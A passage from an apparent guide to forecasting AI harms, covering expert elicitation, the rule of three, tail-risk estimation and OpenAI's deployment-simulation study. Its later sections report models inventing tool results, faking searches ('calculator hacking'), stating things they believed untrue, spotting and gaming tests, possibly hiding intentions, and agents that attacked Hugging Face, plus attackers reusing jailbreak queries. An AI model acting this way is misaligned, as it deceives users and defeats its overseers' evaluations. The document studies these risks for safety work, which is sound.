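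The participants don't have to agree. To complete the register entry, the organiser averages their second answers, which gives a best guess of 5, and separately averages the lower ends and the upper ends of their ranges, which gives, say, 2 and 14.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A caller impersonates a real person, using speech made with the tool, to someone who knows that person, and obtains money |
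| Severity threshold | One victim loses at least $10,000 |
| Exposure | 5 million recordings |
| Period | Losses in 2027, confirmed by 31 March 2028 |
| Forecast | 5 confirmed cases, or 1 per million recordings (80% range: 2 to 14 cases) |
| Safeguards assumed | Random-sentence voice check; watermark in every recording |
| Settled by | Reports from victims, banks and police; an employee outside the release team checks the watermark |
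| Share of real cases confirmed | About 1 in 10 (a guess) |

If customers make ten million recordings, ten cases would match the forecast. The team can also check whether its range is wide enough. Even if the team knew that the true rate was exactly one per million, the count would vary by chance. In a year with five million recordings, it would fall between 2 and 8 about 89% of the time. An 80% range much narrower than that would be overconfident, however well the team knew the rate.

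For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a single fraud above $1 million, experts using IDEA give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. IDEA leaves out the confidence question because few people can say how sure they are of a probability.

Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants, though groups gain little beyond about a dozen. They also suggest having at least two specialists from outside the group read the draft questions. A group that answers by email needs two to six weeks, so a company has to allow for that time before a launch.

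The discussion matters most when somebody has misread a question or knows something the others don't. In the guide's example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at a reef in Australia. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the other guess was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Using the median would have limited the outlier's effect from the start, but the outlier might have been right. The guide therefore favours asking for the reasons behind an extreme answer before considering whether to remove it.

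Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, asked 14 questions about future events such as water temperatures and turtle strandings, and compared the answers with later measurements. The pooled group answers were almost always better than individual answers, and discussion improved both. These questions suited the method because scientists monitor the reef often and the weather does not react to forecasts. Criminals change their methods when a company blocks one, so a release team should expect larger errors.

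### Weighting experts by test questions

IDEA usually gives everyone's estimates the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organiser knows but they don't. The voice company could ask how many of last year's complaints about its older speech software concerned impersonation.

For each question, an expert typically gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should therefore fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from these shares at least as far as this expert did. The *information score*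 rises as the expert's ranges get narrower, so experts can't gain much weight by giving ranges so wide that they always contain the truth. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The group's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

If a perfectly calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions, on average one correct answer will fall outside them. Five or more would fall outside in only about one such test in 600, so an expert who misses five gets almost no weight, regardless of seniority.

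The main evidence for performance weights comes from a database of past expert studies at Delft University of Technology. Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 of these studies as showing that performance weights can further improve group judgements. A fair comparison needs cross-validation, which means setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the group on the rest. Otherwise the weighted group would look good because its weights were fitted to the same questions used to score it.

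The voice company averaged the ends of ranges, but Hemming and colleagues report that two large cross-validation studies found this performs poorly compared with averaging whole probability distributions. If one expert expects 1 to 3 frauds and another expects 21 to 23, averaging the ends gives 11 to 13, which neither believes. Averaging the distributions would keep both possibilities. The guide still recommends averaging the ends because it is quick and participants understand it, but a team whose members disagree this strongly should also record the separate ranges.

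Performance weights have weaknesses too. Ten questions are a small sample. An expert whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated has a 7% chance of missing three or more, while an overconfident expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most one and so looking well calibrated. The test questions must also demand the same kind of judgement as the real ones, because someone who knows last year's complaints may be no better at predicting new forms of fraud. Cooke co-wrote one of the two cross-validation studies, which is a reason to want independent tests, though it does not make the study's results wrong. Good test questions also take time to prepare, and *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) observes that most practitioners already have to balance best practice against practical constraints.

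A release team without suitable test questions does better to weight its experts' forecasts equally at first than to weight them by rank or confidence. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average. If the company keeps every private forecast, after a few launches it will have highly relevant test questions and a track record for each expert.

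### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Some harms are so rare that no team could check its estimate within a useful time. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event if something else happens first, and teams can often check whether the first thing has happened much sooner than they can check the event.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a stated capability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams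 of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the research organisation SecureBio tested top virologists for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the stated capabilities, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

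Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that 1.5% is now the relevant figure. The 0.3% covered futures with and without the capability. An expert who held both figures could not have given its early arrival more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the capability has arrived, the futures without it drop out of the estimate. (The two medians may come from different experts, so this arithmetic holds strictly only for one person's answers.)

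However, there are reasons not to adopt the 1.5% automatically. An expert who learns that a model has passed the test may conclude that the test has less to do with making weapons than she had thought. An expert who expected the capability after 2030 may also have assumed that its arrival by 2026 would require much faster progress in every field, including fields that make epidemics more likely. In that case, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% overstates how much this one capability adds to the risk.

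The study treated safeguards in the same way. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if two measures were also in place. First, companies would protect their most advanced models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and keep the models' parameters private. Second, major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the measures also brought the risk close to the baseline if only a tenth of non-experts could make the virus. A developer that has protected only its own model can't enter 0.4% in its register, because that figure applies only if other developers and legislators also act.

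The estimates of epidemic risk will remain almost untested even after 2028, because all of them imply that a year without such an epidemic is very likely. Within months, AI capabilities had advanced faster than the participants forecast. This is evidence about how well the participants predict AI progress, but not about how well they judge the way capabilities lead to epidemics.

Conditional forecasts are most useful when a team writes them down before it runs a test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a panel how its estimate of outbreak risk would depend on the results of a laboratory trial with novices. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI help succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Likewise, before testing its voice check, the voice company could write down that it will raise its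 forecast from 5 frauds to 20 if testers get past the check in more than a tenth of their attempts. Managers who dislike the result will then find it harder to explain away.

### How checkable is the MIT survey?

The survey of 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has several features of a checkable forecast. The forecast period ends in September 2030, and some thresholds for catastrophe are numerical, such as a million deaths. If an AI-designed pathogen killed two million people in 2029, hardly anyone would dispute that a catastrophe had occurred. For each risk, experts also divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, which shows their uncertainty better than a single rating would.

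Less extreme outcomes would be harder to classify. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But the level below still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. The scale also has no rule for whether to add up losses over the five years. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. A loss of $20 billion a year falls into the gap if only one year is counted, but reaches the catastrophic level if all five are added up.

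Many of the harms have no numerical threshold. For democratic norms, the catastrophic level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and two careful observers in 2030 could easily disagree about whether it had been reached. Another panellist asked whether "harm" meant the total damage or only the difference from a world without AI. The answer matters for fraud and discrimination, which existed long before AI and would continue without it.

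The 24 risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics", which means developers racing each other, is more a possible cause of many harmful events than a harmful event itself. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur. If the 18 risks that experts put above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%, but if they all depended on the same causes, it could be as low as the highest single estimate, 21.5%. Readers therefore can't infer from the survey how surprising it would be to reach September 2030 without a catastrophe.

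Its two scenarios also make the estimates hard to check, because whatever happens, a defender could say that the scenario's condition was not met. One scenario assumes no additional safeguards, but governments and companies will probably have added some by 2030. The other assumes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have taken that phrase to mean different policies.

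These weaknesses matter because readers treat the numbers as measurements. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for a wider audience, leads with the finding that 18 risks reach at least 10%. In the full paper, the 10% is only a reference level, and small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The survey can still help set priorities because it compares many risks on one scale. To make part of it checkable, one could replace the entry "dangerous capabilities" with a sentence such as "By 30 September 2030, a single attack has killed more than a million people, and at least two of three named reviewers conclude that it would not have succeeded without an AI system." This sentence covers much less than the original entry, so the experts would have to make a new probability estimate.

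### Hazards missing from the list

Even carefully worded entries cover only the hazards a team has thought of. One way to find others is a *premortem*, in which everyone imagines that the launch has gone badly and privately writes down what happened. At the voice company, someone might describe a man who torments his former partner with calls in her dead father's voice. The fraud entry would not cover this, because no money changes hands. But a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, since people judge probability partly by what comes easily to mind. The premortem should therefore only add candidates to the list, and the team can estimate their probabilities later in the usual private rounds.

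People outside the company will think of different failures. IDEA can also help to collect them. In the *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. For the *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which also dealt with AI, organisers recruited 33 people from eight countries, including philosophers, neuroscientists and members of the armed forces. The organisers asked for novel, plausible, high-impact issues and set how specific each one had to be. A company could collect suggestions from people who deal with the victims of its hazards, such as bank fraud staff or workers at a women's refuge, before showing them its own list.

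Some hazards will still be missing, so the register needs an entry for "something else". Suppose the company's earlier launches led to twelve incidents, three of them from hazards on no list. Listed hazards then caused three quarters of the incidents. If the listed hazards for the new tool add up to six expected incidents, the team should expect about eight in total, two of them from unlisted hazards. Twelve incidents is a small sample, so the true share from unlisted hazards could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%, which would mean anything from less than one extra incident to about eight.

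This entry also needs a rule to decide which incidents were unlisted. The company might count an incident as listed only if an outsider reading the entry could have named a safeguard against it. The team can't use a reserve for unknown hazards to decide which safeguard to build, but the reserve can justify keeping some staff free after the launch and making sure they can switch off voice copying within an hour.

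## Estimating failure rates before release

The voice company based its forecast on the judgement of five employees. A team can also measure a risk by running the system thousands of times before launch and counting the failures. But a popular chatbot has millions of conversations every day, far more than a test of that size covers, and testers rarely write the way customers do.

### What a clean test shows

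Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations with a new chatbot and finds no failures. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, or 1 in 1,000 for this test.

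According to the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients. For 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. If customers hold ten million conversations a day, there could still be up to 10,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test conversations without a failure.

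The amount of testing a forecast of harm needs depends on how often failures cause harm. The pharmacy chain's forecast of a 10% chance of a hospital case in three million conversations implied about one case per 28 million. If one wrong dose in a thousand puts somebody in hospital, the forecast holds only if the chatbot states a wrong dose at most once in 28,000 conversations. To show that, the chain would need about 84,000 test conversations without a wrong dose. With only 3,000, its upper bound on the wrong-dose rate would be 28 times too high to support the forecast.

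The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 conversations consist of 100 questions, each worded 30 ways, and the chatbot responds the same way to every wording of a question, the developer has in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3 in 100. The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on methods for medical reviewers, recommends that reviewers who find a "zero events" result ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the developer's graders recognise only 60% of failures, the 3,000 conversations count as only 1,800, and the bound rises to 1 in 600.

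A cautious team that enters the bound in its risk register as an estimate can cause problems when somebody uses the number in a later calculation, according to Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose one hazard has had 300 tests without a failure, and another has had 30,000 tests with 20 failures. A team that ranks hazards by their upper bounds will put its engineers on the first, with a bound of 1 in 100, when that hazard mainly needs more tests. The same problem occurs in drug safety, where regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects that turn up only after a drug's launch. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

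A best estimate needs an assumption about what rates were plausible before the test. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, one common formula, (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1) for *k* failures in *n* tests, gives a rate of about 1 in 6,000. Another, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives about 1 in 3,000, although both are meant to assume as little as possible. The developer can make a better estimate by using what it already knows about the system. If the previous version failed once in 50,000 conversations and the new one differs little, the test had a 94% chance of finding no failures at the old rate, so the clean result should hardly change the estimate.

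### Rare answers to the same question

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. Testers often put each question to a model only once, which can miss these rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with published parameters. When the models always chose the most likely next word, four of the five gave a harmful answer to at most 1.6% of the requests. When the models chose words partly at random, as they usually do, and the researchers tried each request 10,000 times, the same four gave at least one harmful answer to between 18% and 74% of the requests.

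An automatic grader judged the answers. With 10,000 tries per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. However, the same grader judged every model's answers, and for one model it flagged answers to only 18% of the requests. False alarms can therefore explain the higher figures only if they were much more frequent for some models than for others.

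Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is impractical. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample answers from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives an answer one time in ten and the original model gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The average weight over all the samples, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, where plain sampling would most likely have found no harmful answers. The technique requires access to a model's internals,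 so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Researchers have found that harmless rewording can change the probability that a request causes a failure by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when the next customer words it differently.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead, and need only the model's responses. They start with random prompts, keep those that drew the most severe responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and 30% of the final prompts reach the severity of interest, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce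 extremely long responses. But they draw their prompts from a mathematical distribution over strings of words rather than from prompts people have typed, and the results changed substantially when they used a different distribution. They warn that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often failures happen in deployment.

### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tested

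A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this by extrapolating from the test queries. They choose an output that the model should never give and measure each test query's *elicitation probability p*, the chance that the query produces that output. Most queries have a tiny *p*. The risk comes mainly from the few queries with the highest *p*, and a larger deployment is likely to include some with even higher values.

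To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p*. Let *Q* be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory predicts that for many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line as the score rises:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Since log(1/*n*) is the same as −log *n*, rearranging gives

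*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

and converting the score back gives *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Equation 5 in the paper has log *n* − *b* in the bracket, which does not follow from the line before it.

Suppose the top query in a hundred has a *p* of 0.0001 and the top query in a thousand has a *p* of 0.001. Then −log *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a drop of a quarter. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries reduces −log *p* by another quarter.

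| Query | −log *p* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |

The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the harmful output about once in fifty tries, though no query in the test did so more than about once in a thousand. Multiplying *p* by ten at each step would have given 0.1, and two steps later an impossible probability of 10. The double logarithm keeps the estimate from exceeding 1, because −log *p* can shrink towards zero but never become negative. With *a* at about −8.0 and *b* at about −22.4, the formula as printed would give 0.99 instead of 0.02, because it has the wrong sign in front of *b*. A team can catch such a mistake by entering *n* = 100 and checking that the formula returns the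 measured 0.0001.

A harmful output can become likely over many queries even when each query is unlikely to produce it. For example, 100,000 queries, each with a *p* of 0.00003, together have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Jones and colleagues use the same fitted tail to forecast this combined risk as well as the highest *p*.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses were often large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the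 scores. Even 34% is uncomfortable for a release decision, because underestimates falsely reassure developers.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, but users could get the same information in other words. A smaller experiment counted responses containing a key term in any wording. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but it covered a single model.

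All the forecasts assume that queries in deployment will be of the same kind as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues tested no other case. They checked the forecasts against a larger set of queries written by the same model as the smaller set, not against an actual deployment. The method estimates how much worse failures get as the number of queries grows, if the developer already has a representative sample of what people will ask.

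### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has a model in use can estimate failure rates for its next model from records of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The team draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next response. An automatic audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list, and the team adds any it finds. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, then checks every response for each kind of misbehaviour on the list, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new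 model, so the team can compare the forecast with the share flagged in actual use.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven concerned unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and most of the others concerned dishonest behaviour, such as inventing search results. The sample excluded business customers, users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold in those cases.

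Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 tested the method without hindsight. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. This was more than a month after the release but one day before anybody on the team looked at the outcomes, so the new forecasts could not have been fitted to the results. However, OpenAI did not have these new forecasts when it decided to release the model. Williams and colleagues later found two errors in the figures they used for comparison. Correcting both made their method look worse, and they report the corrected results.

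### How accurate the forecasts were

Even knowing only whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three launches, 13 rates of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that the prompts missed were in extremist content, where the test found no failures in any model and so could not indicate a direction.

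These percentages somewhat overstate the simulation's accuracy, because a team can't know before launch which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts were right 16 times. Eighteen of the 27 came from launches that the team analysed afterwards.

The actual rates were harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. On the measure that Williams and colleagues preregistered, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000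 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating things it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

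The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, a change that the previous rate could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the team observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. At ten million responses a day, a developer relying on this forecast would have expected 170 cases a day and seen 3,520.

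Before launch, a team knows only the previous rate and the forecast. The two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight of the 20 categories, and in five of those eight the observed rate moved in the forecast direction. A large forecast change therefore justifies investigation, but not yet relaxing a safeguard.

The evidence that the audit can find unlisted hazards comes from one case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated launch would have found it before release, but they already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000.

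### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people hold different conversations with the new model. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulation. This removed the second source, so any remaining difference from the real rates came from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with the original forecast, which used the same model and environment but conversations from GPT-5.2, so this difference came from the conversations.

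The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, their next forecasts should be clearly better, but they have not yet published results from a launch that show this.

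This comparison needs conversations with the new model, but a team can run a similar check before launch by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, against 56.0 in real use, so the simulation was already known to underestimate harassment. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in proportion, from 36.5 to 54.4, would have brought it much closer to the observed 63.4. However, the same correction would have worsened the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent crime. Teams should probably use the check to decide how far to trust a forecast, and adjust the number only where the same bias has appeared at several launches.

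The conversations also vary. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept changing the instructions it gives ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get a broad mix, but now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

Realistic simulation is harder when the model uses tools. Files that a user once asked the old model to edit have since changed, and letting an unreleased model edit live files could cause the damage the team wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The team tested this on 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding assistant. A third model compared the real last turn of a session with a simulated one, and labelled the simulated turn as the real one in only 11.6%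 of pairs. When the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, that share rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. Because the test covered only the last turn, it doesn't show how well the method works for agents that run for days.

### When models recognise a test

A language model may respond differently if its input looks like a test, so a low failure rate in testing may not carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests by showing it complete conversations and asking whether each was real or a test. It classified 99% to 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions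 or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested. Such remarks appeared in 27% of conversations from a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.02% of real conversations. They never appeared in a well-known set of programming tasks, although GPT-5.2 classified every one of those conversations as a test when asked. Recognition therefore seems most likely to distort tests of whether a model behaves well.

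The team also looked for reasoning about how someone would check or score the answer, which it calls *metagaming*. This appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI has seen that a focus on scoring can lead to harm, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test scored them.

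Replayed conversations had slightly lower rates than real ones on all three measures. A commenter on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, which make a model suspect a test and are less common in a simple replay. None of these measurements shows how much better a model behaves when it recognises a test, so a team can't correct test results for that effect and can only prefer tests that are hard to recognise.

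The measurements of reasoning also depend on models still writing down what they are considering. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of their written reasoning or learn to hide their intentions. The same problem affects several of the 20 categories, because a grader needs to see a model's belief in its reasoning to tell that the model stated something it believed untrue.

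### A weaker version with public chats

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's records, but they can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. By the rule of three, a behaviour needs a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size.

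Williams and colleagues found that private conversations gave more accurate estimates than public ones. Over three launches, the average error was a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent records and 2.44 with WildChat, a public dataset. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but hardly accurate enough to choose between two similar models.

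The old chats are least useful for behaviour that involves tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. For the six categories most closely tied to such tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. They also give an average factor of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories together. Most of those categories are among the six, so the two figures are hard to reconcile and the exact size of the gap is unclear.

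Public chats can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 public chats with 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to judge the responses. Eleven of these models also appeared in a comparison based on Anthropic's Petri tests, which use invented scenarios about deception and other serious misconduct, and the two rankings of those models agreed almost perfectly. This may mean that everyday conversations reveal something about serious misconduct, but it may equally mean that Petri's overall score depends mostly on everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same ranking.

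### New uses, adaptive attackers and slow harms

Replaying conversations can reveal hazards that invented tests miss because nobody listed them. If lonely customers already talk to the pharmacy's chatbot at night, some of their conversations will be in the sample. But replay can't cover uses that the new product makes possible, because there are no records of them. If the chain lets its chatbot order prescriptions for the first time, no earlier conversation contains an order. Extrapolating with the method of Jones and colleagues doesn't help either, because it extends the tail of the existing queries and can't add a new kind.

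Sample size also limits these estimates. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling dangerous conversations and then correcting for this, as importance sampling does for answers. Until this has been shown to work on real traffic, developers have to look for such failures with targeted tests and *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible, but its success rate is a poor guide to how often the failure will occur in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately choose dangerous prompts.

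Attackers are a separate problem because they don't choose their queries at random. An attacker who finds a query with a *p* of 0.02, like the worst one in the table of extrapolated values, can repeat it. The rule of three, used in reverse, gives a 95% chance of success within about 150 attempts, and the attacker can post the query online for others. A team can't predict how soon this will happen from a rate of one dangerous query in 100,000. The records that OpenAI replays contain attacks on the old model, and attackers will change their approach once they see how the new one responds. For deliberate misuse, a team learns more by measuring how many attempts, how much time and how much skill a capable attacker needs, and whether the company would notice and block the account first.

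Some harms build up over many conversations, and a test of single responses can miss them entirely. A chatbot can be kind to a lonely customer in each of 200 conversations and still leave her more isolated after a year. The replay method generates one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues found in early trials that simulating several turns hardly improved their forecasts, but those forecasts were about faults a grader can see in one response. The category closest to these slow harms is encouraging emotional reliance, which occurred at three times the forecast rate. Even an accurate forecast would have covered only how often responses encourage dependence, not how many people became dependent. To find out whether customers who talk to its chatbot every night lose touch with their friends, the pharmacy chain would have to follow the same people for months, which it can't do before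 launch.

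## Gathering evidence after launch

Once customers are using a system, a team can observe harms that it could only estimate before, including some that take months to develop. Teams usually release the system to a small group, check what happens, fix the faults they find, add tests for them, and repeat with more users. They need several sources of evidence because each misses faults that another can find.

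### Starting with a small release

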